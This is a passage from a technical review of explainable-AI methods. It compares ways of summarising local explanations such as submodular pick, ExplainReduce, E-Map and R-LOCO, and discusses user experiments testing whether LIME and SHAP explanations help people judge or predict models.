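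$$L_{ij}=\ell\big(g_i(x_j),f(x_j)\big),$$

whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the error of local model $i$ on input $j$. The aim is to choose a small set $S$ of rows, called proxies. The method offers three objectives.

The first is data coverage, the share of inputs that at least one proxy predicts within an error limit $\varepsilon$:

$$C(S,\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\Big|\Big\{j:\min_{i\in S}L_{ij}\le\varepsilon\Big\}\Big| .$$

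The second is the average loss when each input uses its best proxy, which should be as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(S)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\min_{i\in S}L_{ij} .$$

The third balances the two:

$$U(S)=\lambda\,C(S,\varepsilon)+(1-\lambda)\,\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{base}}-\mathcal{L}(S)}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{base}}} .$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{base}}$ is the loss of a baseline, such as a single simple model, and $\lambda$ is 0.5 by default. For all three objectives, a greedy algorithm adds the local model with the largest gain at each step, as in submodular pick.

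The objectives can lead to different selections. Take three local models, five inputs, an error limit of 0.2 and a starting loss of 1.5.

| Local model | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 | Inputs covered | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.86 |
| Q | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.30 |
| R | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 | 1.24 |

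When maximising coverage, the algorithm picks P and then R, which together cover every input with an average loss of 0.10. It picks the same pair under the balanced objective. When minimising loss, it starts with Q, which is mediocre everywhere, and then adds P. This pair has a loss of 0.18 and covers only three inputs.

Coverage and the balanced objective have the same guarantee as submodular pick, at least 63% of the best possible value. For the loss, the guarantee applies to the improvement over the starting point:

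$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{base}}-\mathcal{L}(S_{\text{greedy}})\ge\left(1-\tfrac{1}{e}\right)\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{base}}-\mathcal{L}(S^*)\big),$$

where $S^*$ is the best set of the same size. In the example, the greedy pair achieves 1.32 of a possible improvement of 1.40, or 94%, but its loss is still 80% higher than necessary. Something similar happened in a comparison with exact solutions on four datasets, using 100 LIME explanations and five proxies. Greedy coverage averaged 97% to 99% of the optimum, while the greedy loss averaged 1.25 to 2.1 times the optimum on the training data. On new data, the average ratio was at most 1.2.

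The full tests covered twelve datasets, half with numerical outputs and half with classes. The datasets ranged from about 2,000 used cars to 266,000 simulated particle jets, and the black boxes included neural networks, random forests and boosted trees. For many combinations of dataset and explanation method, five proxies predicted the black box's outputs on new data about as well as 500 local models did, and sometimes better. Adding more proxies helped little. A few broadly useful models may do better than 500 because each of the 500 can overfit its own input.

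In the jet data, the task was to tell whether a quark or a gluon had produced each jet. The method reduced 500 explanations to four logistic regressions whose coefficients agreed with physical theory. One, for example, gave high positive weights to two measures of a jet's width, and wider jets are more typical of gluons.

This approach can also separate the two groups at Bank B. A local model in which high income lowers the risk works only for employees, and one in which high income raises the risk works only for the self-employed, so the method needs one of each to cover both groups. However, it requires explanations that can predict the output for other inputs, so someone must first turn a bare list of attributions into a formula.

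### Rival selection methods and the census result

*ExplainReduce* compared its balanced version with three other ways of combining explanations. The first two were submodular pick and GLocalX (Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues, 2021), which merges local decision rules into a global set. A local rule might be "if the applicant is at most 25, works as a clerk and earns at most 900, refuse the loan". The third was an integer-programming method by Li, Cummings and Mintz that looks for an exactly optimal set of explanations. It rewards a set for having explanations within a fixed distance of many inputs and penalises wrong classifications.

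On the census data, the balanced version matched or beat all three in both loss and coverage. It was usually at least as good on the other datasets, although GLocalX did slightly better on the telescope data. The balanced version and submodular pick ran in seconds, while GLocalX and integer programming took hundreds or thousands. The two slower methods work only for classifiers, and GLocalX requires rules.

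The comparison favours the method whose objectives include both measures. Submodular pick selects explanations based on the features they display rather than trying to reproduce the black box's outputs, and a user may learn something from these explanations even if they predict other cases badly.

On the census data, a single linear model fitted to all the data had a lower loss on new cases than even the full set of local models, but it covered only about 60% of the data. As local model Q in the example shows, a model that is slightly wrong everywhere can have a low average loss but poor coverage.

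The two measures also use the proxies differently. Coverage counts an input if any proxy fits it, which can only be checked with the black box's output. For a new person, the software has to choose a proxy without that output. In these tests it used the one assigned to the most similar training case, and the error can be large when the choice is wrong. Having several proxies also raises coverage by itself. Five unrelated proxies that each fitted a random 17% of inputs would together cover about 60%.

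For the census model, then, the proxies are more useful as evidence that simple local descriptions exist than for predicting what the black box will do next. A single global linear model is also worth fitting, since it takes almost no extra work and may be enough.

### Dividing the inputs into regions

A reader can't apply a local explanation to a new case without knowing where it is valid. *Equi-explanation Maps* (Chowdhury, Rahimi and Allan, 2022) therefore adds boundaries to explanations. Its method, E-Map, starts with a box covering the full range of every feature and computes an explanation at each corner. If the explanations differ too much, it cuts the box in two along the feature that makes the most difference and repeats the process on each half. It then merges boxes with similar explanations.

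They compared E-Map with submodular pick on heart disease and diabetes data, using four regions for E-Map and four explanations for submodular pick. They predicted each new case with the explanation of its region for E-Map, and with the nearest picked explanation for submodular pick. On average over four classifiers, E-Map's predictions matched the black box's for 86% of cases on the heart data and 88% on the diabetes data. Submodular pick's matched for 49% and 56%, which is close to chance. But E-Map gave the reader about five times as many numbers, and the test cases were random points within the feature ranges, not real patients. E-Map also suits only data with few features, because a box has 256 corners with eight features and over a million with 20.

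R-LOCO, by Amoukou and Brunel, finds regions from the features' importance. The analyst trains one model with all the features and one without each feature in turn. For each input, the importance of feature $j$ is the increase in squared error when it is missing:

$$\Delta_j=\frac{\big(y-f_{-j}(x)\big)^2-\big(y-f(x)\big)^2}{\operatorname{Var}(y)} .$$

R-LOCO groups inputs with similar lists of $\Delta_j$ and averages the lists within each group. A new input gets the averages of the group it is closest to. The method needs only a table of inputs and outputs, so it works when nobody can query the black box. But it then describes the retrained models, which may differ from the black box.

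In the switching model, R-LOCO put 97% of the features in use in the top two, compared with 53% for LIME and 41% for Shapley values. Grouping by importance works well in this case because inputs on the two sides of the switch have large values of $\Delta_j$ for different features. Grouping by the inputs themselves lowered the score to 89%. The average feature values on the two sides differ only in the switch, and variation in the other features obscures that difference.

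On a harder model with interactions and two switches, R-LOCO's score fell to 67%, against 44% for both Shapley values and LIME. Its score rose to 94% when it was given the correct groups, so most of the errors came from the grouping. All these models have sharply separated regions, which suits R-LOCO.

Amoukou and Brunel also tested boosted trees on two real datasets by setting features to zero in order of importance and measuring the loss of accuracy. R-LOCO did best on the diabetes data, where averaging SHAP values within clusters was no better than using each person's own SHAP values. On Californian house prices, R-LOCO was best at finding the three most important features, but FDT, which looks for regions where explanation methods agree, was slightly better after that.

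R-LOCO fails for Bank B. Amoukou and Brunel give a counterexample of the same kind, a model in which one feature reverses the effect of another. Squared errors have no sign, so the two groups look identical. Amoukou and Brunel suggest adding the signed change in the output, but that doesn't separate the groups either. Without income, the best prediction for any applicant at Bank B is the average. A high-income employee and a low-income self-employed person both score 2 below the average, so their signed changes are the same. To tell the two groups apart, a method has to record how the output changes with income, as a local linear model does.

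### Selecting features or typical cases

A summary can also consist of a few features and no individual explanations. Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, look for a small set $K$ of features that nearly determines the classifier's decision. They measure this by the chance that two random inputs with the same values for the features in $K$ get the same label:

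$$\Pr\big[f(x)=f(z)\,\big|\,z_K=x_K\big].$$

If Bank B accepts applicants with below-average risk, this chance is 50% when $K$ is empty or contains only income or only employment status, and 100% when it contains both. A greedy search that adds one feature at a time therefore can't detect that either is useful. Koriche and Bounia search for combinations of features with a method based on Fourier analysis, which is guaranteed to come close to the best set when the features are independent. For neural networks, it found the best set more often than a greedy search did, especially when the sets were larger. The method identifies the features but not the direction of their effects.

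Prototypes are typical cases from the data, and explaining a model with them requires no attributions. A system might justify its label for a photograph of a bird by showing prototypes with similar plumage. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo added criticisms, which are cases that the prototypes represent poorly. A set of loan applicants might have an ordinary salaried employee as a prototype and someone with a very high income and no job as a criticism.

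This avoids the computation and the errors that come with attributions, and it works for photographs, where submodular pick has no consistent features to count. But if the analyst chooses the cases from the data alone, the cases reveal nothing specific to the model. Banks A and B have the same mix of applicants, so they would get the same prototypes. If each bank's scores were shown beside the prototypes, the reader would see a difference but would have to work out the reason.

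| Method | What it selects or produces | What it optimises | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | One ranking of features | Nothing, since it is an average | SHAP values for many inputs |
| NormLIME | One score per feature, overall or for each class | Nothing, since it is a weighted average | Features that mean the same in every input |
| Submodular pick | A few explained predictions | Feature coverage | Attributions for every candidate |
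| GAM | One typical explanation per group, with the group's size | Small ranking distances within groups | Attributions with few zeros |
| *ExplainReduce* | A few local models | Data coverage, average loss or both | Local models that can predict other inputs |
| GLocalX | A merged set of rules | Imitation of the black box | Local rules for a classifier |
| Integer programming | A few local models | Inputs near an explanation, and few wrong labels | A classifier, a distance between inputs and much computing time |
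| E-Map | Regions with boundaries and an explanation for each | Similar explanations within each region | Few features and many queries to the black box |
| R-LOCO | Groups of inputs with average importances | Similar importances within each group | Inputs, outputs and one retrained model per feature |
| Small feature sets | A few features | The chance that inputs sharing their values get the same label | Queries to a classifier and independent features |
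| Prototypes and criticisms | Typical and badly represented cases | How well the cases represent the data | A measure of similarity between inputs |

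## What experiments with users have found

Testing whether explanations help people judge a model requires an experiment, because coverage, average loss and the other scores behind the selection methods can be calculated without any readers. Ribeiro and colleagues ran several experiments in 2016, with both simulated users and people, and later researchers repeated parts of them with stricter comparisons.

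### Simulated users

In one test, a simulated user had to decide which predictions to trust. Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers on reviews of books and DVDs and labelled a random 25% of the features untrustworthy. A prediction counted as untrustworthy if deleting those features from the review changed it. The simulated user saw only the explanation. With LIME, it distrusted a prediction if deleting the untrustworthy words from the linear surrogate changed the surrogate's prediction. LIME did better than three other explanation methods for every classifier tested.

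Part of this lead comes from the rules the researchers gave the simulated user. Two of the rival methods don't measure how much each word contributes, so for these methods the user rejected any prediction whose explanation contained an untrustworthy word. If a quarter of all words are untrustworthy, a random list of ten has a 94% chance of containing at least one, so the user would reject almost every prediction.

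In another test, the simulated user chose between two models. Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial features to the reviews. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of the reviews in one class and 20% in the other. In the test data, each appeared in 10% of the reviews in both classes, so a classifier that relied on these features would do well in validation and badly on the test data. The researchers trained pairs of random forests until the validation accuracies were within 0.1 percentage points of each other and the test accuracies were at least 5 points apart.

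The user read $B$ explanations, distrusted every artificial feature in them, and picked the classifier that had fewer predictions depending on those features. Over 800 runs, LIME led the user to the better classifier more often than the greedy word-removal method did. Submodular pick with LIME did best, and its advantage over choosing explanations at random was large when the user saw only a few.

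This design suits submodular pick. The simulated user recognises every artificial feature it sees, so its success depends on how many different features the explanations show, and feature coverage measures something close to this. A human reader might overlook a bad feature or distrust a good one.

### Choosing between two models

For the human version, Ribeiro and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning. They had to choose between the original newsgroup classifier and the one trained without many of the misleading words. The original had higher held-out accuracy but did worse on the 1,638 web pages about atheism and Christianity, so anyone who relied on held-out accuracy would have chosen the wrong one.

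Each worker saw explanations from both classifiers side by side for six documents, with at most six words highlighted in each. Four groups of 100 people got explanations from either LIME or the greedy method, chosen either at random or by submodular pick. All four groups were good at finding the better classifier. People did better with LIME than with the greedy method, and for both methods, submodular pick clearly led to better choices than random selection. According to *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, 75% of people chose correctly with random selection, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

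The comparison between selected and random explanations is sound, because only the selection differed. But no group saw the documents without explanations, so the experiment can't show how much the explanations added. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a study by Groce and colleagues in which participants didn't notice the problems in the newsgroup data even after looking at many mistakes. This suggests the documents alone would not have been enough, but that study used a different task.

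The flaw was also easy to spot. "Posting" is plainly not a religious word, and 22% of the training posts contained it, so six random posts would include at least one with the word about 77% of the time. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (2021) warns that people's prior beliefs can distort such experiments, whether people are choosing the better model or predicting what a model will do.

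*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) reports a similar task with a placebo. In it, 796 Mechanical Turk workers compared models that predicted the price of Airbnb listings, one trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. The correct choice was the model that did better on new listings in New York. Each worker made ten comparisons with one kind of explanation. The placebo group saw random numbers presented as feature importances.

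| Explanation | Correct with 19 features | Correct with 27 features | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
| Weights of a ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |
| Weights of a lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |

The placebo group scored 60.2% even though random numbers contain no information. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people picked whichever model had the smaller error on the listing in front of them, although the instructions told them not to. That rule gives the right answer in five of the ten comparisons with 19 features and six of the ten with 27, which matches the placebo results almost exactly. Without the placebo group, a reader might have credited SHAP with all of the 19.5 points by which its users beat guessing in the 27-feature version. SHAP users beat the placebo group by 9.3 points in that version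 and by only 3.1 in the 19-feature version.

SHAP probably helped less here than LIME did with the newsgroup posts because neither model used an absurd feature. A New York model and a Los Angeles model might both give weight to the number of bedrooms, and few people know what the right weight would be. The explanations listed between 1 and 19 features, and Dinu and colleagues found no evidence that the number of features affected people's choices.

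### Repairing a model and fooling one

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether people could improve the worse newsgroup classifier. Ten workers each read ten explanations of up to ten words and marked the words that the classifier should not use. The researchers deleted those words and retrained the classifier once per worker, which gave ten classifiers. Five new people then repeated the task for each of these, which gave 50 classifiers, and a third round gave 250. The final test used web pages that the workers never saw.

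Accuracy on the web pages rose over the three rounds, and rose more with submodular pick than with randomly chosen explanations. Each chain of three people took just under 11 minutes in total. A chain deleted 200 words on average with submodular pick and 157 with random choice. At least half of the users marked 174 of the 200 for deletion, and all of them marked 68.

People could see at most 300 words in three rounds, so they deleted at least two thirds of what they saw. This is good evidence that submodular pick gives people more faults to correct when a model has many obvious ones. It is less clear whether they needed explained predictions at all, because no group worked from a plain list of the classifier's most influential words, which might have led to the same deletions.

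A later experiment by Arora and colleagues compared local explanations with a global one. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) describes how people edited hotel reviews to make a language model less confident in its prediction without changing what a human reader would understand. LIME's explanations gave them no additional help. The coefficients of a single linear model, trained to imitate the language model on all the reviews, helped them significantly more. A global surrogate may be more useful than a few local explanations for finding words that matter across many reviews.

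### Huskies and wolves

In their best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad image classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier then classified an animal as a wolf whenever the picture had snow or a light background at the bottom.

"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes an experiment with 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. The students saw ten predictions from a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies. Eight were correct, but the classifier mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same ten images with LIME's explanations and answered again.

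| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but there was no control group. Some students might have noticed the snow on a second look at the same ten pictures, or taken the repeated questions as a hint that something was wrong. Twelve had thought of snow before they saw an explanation. The students also knew about misleading correlations from their training, and the researchers had planted a flaw that showed up clearly as a highlighted patch of snow.

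Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, repeated the task with 242 people and two control groups. One control group saw no explanations, and the other saw maps of what catches the eye in each image, which did not depend on the model. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new images without any explanation. Half of the predictions they studied were wrong, so being able to tell a wolf from a husky did not help them predict the model's output.

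Colin and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other pairs of categories: two families of leaves that non-experts find hard to tell apart, and kit foxes and red foxes, which the network often confused. The table shows the share of correct answers in the final session for the control groups and three of the six attribution methods. Grad-CAM uses a network's internal gradients to highlight regions of an image, and occlusion hides one region at a time.

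| What people saw while learning | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Map unrelated to the model | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |
| Occlusion | 78.1% | 82.9% | 55.1% |

The three methods in the table significantly improved people's predictions for huskies and wolves over all three sessions. This supports the 2016 finding with a better design, although Colin and colleagues did not test LIME. SmoothGrad and two other gradient methods improved predictions for the leaves, but no method improved them for the foxes.

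They think the reason is that an attribution map shows which part of an image the model used, but not which property of that part mattered. If the map highlights a patch of snow, the location is explanation enough, but if it highlights the ear on both kinds of fox, users can't tell whether the model used the ear's shape, size or colour. In their data, attribution helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. A method's faithfulness to the model, as scored by a standard automatic measure, didn't predict how much it helped people.

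### Flaws that nobody has pointed out

In practice, people often don't know what flaw to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how much this matters. They trained image classifiers to rely on an artificial signal, such as a hospital tag or a blurred background, and asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely don't deploy) to 5 (definitely deploy). They told only some of the participants to watch for misleading signals.

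People who did not get the warning gave a flawed model a median rating of 4 with no explanation and 3 with each of three kinds of explanation. They became more doubtful with the explanations but did not clearly reject the model. Among people who got the warning, the median was still 3 with SmoothGrad and fell to 2 only with TCAV, which measures how strongly a model responds to a concept the user names.

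The experiment did not include LIME or SHAP, and attributions for text may work better, since a word such as "Posting" has a meaning that a faint blur lacks. But part of the difficulty would affect any attribution method, because an explanation of an image without the tag can't highlight the tag. Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise checking images that contain the suspected signal, which only helps someone who already suspects it. In their automatic tests, attribution maps also often highlighted a tag that the model did not use.

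*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replied that some explanations may reveal unknown signals. It proposed a way to score explanation methods on this task but did not test people, who can miss the difference between a flawed model and a sound one even when an explanation contains enough information to tell them apart.

### Dividing credit as people do

In 2017, Lundberg and Lee explained a simple rule to Mechanical Turk workers, asked them to divide the credit for its output, and checked which attribution method gave the same numbers. Thirty people divided a sickness score of 2 between fever and cough. Another 52 divided the $5 that three men earned for the best quiz result among them. The most common answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT.

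The most common answer is not necessarily the one most people gave. If 12 of the 30 people gave the same division and the other 18 each gave a different one, the division given by the 12 would still be the most common. People can also arrive at the Shapley values without using the logic behind the formula. For the sickness score, anyone who thinks that the two symptoms deserve equal credit and that the credit should add up to 2 will answer 1 and 1. In the quiz, splitting the $5 in proportion to the men's scores of 5, 4 and 0 gives $2.78, $2.22 and nothing, which matches the Shapley answer when rounded to the nearest dollar.

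The results are evidence against methods that give one of two interchangeable symptoms more credit than the other, or whose numbers don't sum to the correct total. But they don't show that people would understand SHAP's numbers for a model they had never seen. Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, makes a related objection to judging explanations by their similarity to human reasoning. A model may solve a task in a way that no person would, and an accurate explanation would then be judged poor.

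### Predicting what a model will do

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict its output for new inputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured this ability in 32 undergraduates who had studied some computer science or statistics. The students predicted a model's outputs before and after seeing explanations, giving 2,166 answers in total. In half of the test, they predicted outputs for new inputs. In the other half, they saw an input with the model's output and predicted how the model would respond to an edited version. The model's predictions were right and wrong equally often, so a student who always gave the true label would match the model only half the time.

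LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 percentage points on census data about income, from an average of about 71%, with a margin of error of 8.8 points. On film reviews it raised accuracy by 1.0 point, from about 63%, with a margin of 9.6. None of the other four methods had a clear effect on either kind of data. If no method worked, at least one of the ten comparisons would still show a result as strong as LIME's on the census data about 13% of the time. The margin for the film reviews is wide enough that LIME might have helped there without the test detecting it.

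An explanation can mislead a reader about how edits to a text will affect a model's prediction. A model rated the film review "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and LIME gave five words weights below 0.04, with an intercept of 0.91. Changing three of those words made the prediction negative, although a reader would expect from the small weights that changing a few of them would make little difference.

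In a before-and-after design, everyone sees the explanations second, so improvement from practice can be mistaken for an effect of the explanations. Colin and colleagues avoided this problem by using separate groups.

Other evidence points to modest benefits. In *Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials* (2022), people correctly predicted a neural network's decisions 65% of the time with LIME's explanations. They were correct 67% of the time for a linear model that needed no separate explanation, and 71% for the paper's own readable model. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), 36 of 46 participants who used LIME or SHAP said the information was not enough to apply to a new case. Among those who used SHAP, people with more machine learning experience tended to score higher.

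### Confidence and overconfidence

An explanation can make people feel that they understand a model when they don't. Hase and Bansal asked their students to rate each explanation from 1 to 7. LIME had the highest average rating on film reviews, 4.8, although it hardly improved anyone's predictions there. The ratings did not predict whether a student would answer correctly. The method in *LIMEtree* (2020) uses a small decision tree as the surrogate. In a pilot study for that paper, every participant found LIME's explanations easy or very easy to use, but they did worse with LIME than with the trees.

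Kaur and colleagues observed and surveyed data scientists who used tools including the SHAP software. According to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, many of these data scientists didn't know what a SHAP analysis represents but used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. The paper also cites a 2019 experiment that found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct.

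Galinkin worries most about medicine, because people tend to believe an algorithm even when its explanations are wrong or random. Highlighting a region of a scan also does not tell a doctor what in that region mattered. The experiments with LIME and SHAP described above mostly used students and crowd workers, so they are weak evidence for or against his concern about doctors. A radiologist would recognise more of the implausible features than a crowd worker, but would have less time to read each explanation.

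### Selected examples against random ones

In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) retested whether submodular pick chooses more helpful examples than random selection. Participants had to tell real hotel reviews from fake ones written by people who had never stayed at the hotel. A simple linear classifier gets 86% of these reviews right. The researchers wanted to know whether people could learn the classifier's patterns from ten examples, each with the ten most important words highlighted.

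Lai and colleagues assigned 480 Mechanical Turk workers to six groups of 80. One group received no training. The others studied random examples, examples chosen by submodular pick, examples chosen so that important words came up repeatedly, written guidelines, or the guidelines together with the repeated-word examples. Everyone then judged 20 new reviews without help. The researchers had preregistered the prediction that selected examples would beat random ones.

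The prediction failed, as accuracy was around 60% after every kind of training and did not differ significantly between selected and random examples. Only the groups given random examples or guidelines did significantly better than the untrained group. With 80 people in each group judging 20 reviews each, the difference between two groups has a margin of error of at least 3.4 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit but would probably have detected one of ten points.

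Lai and colleagues had also interviewed 16 students who tried the training in person. All 12 who studied examples were confused about why certain words were signs of a fake. One was "Chicago", which is a sign because people who invent a stay tend to name the city instead of specific places. Many of the students memorised words. Better coverage would have given them more words to memorise, which may be why it didn't help.

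In a further experiment with 480 people, highlights during the task helped more than training alone. Accuracy rose from about 60% to about 70% when colours showed which words pointed to a real review and which to a fake. Highlights that didn't show this distinction made no significant difference. Even with help, people remained less accurate than the classifier.

*Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers* (2022) used the same kind of reviews and also chose its ten training examples by submodular pick. It compared four explanation methods, with 100 participants in total. It used submodular pick for all four methods, so its results can't show whether the selection helped.

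The two experiments asked people to do different things, so the retest does not overturn the 2016 result. In 2016, the workers had the explanations in front of them and looked for words that a classifier should not use. Variety was valuable because each new word could reveal another fault. Lai and colleagues asked people to remember the words and apply them to a task they found hard. The classifier had labelled all ten training examples correctly, so people had no mistakes to learn from. The experiments therefore support using submodular pick to find obvious faults in a text classifier, but not to teach people the patterns that a classifier has found.
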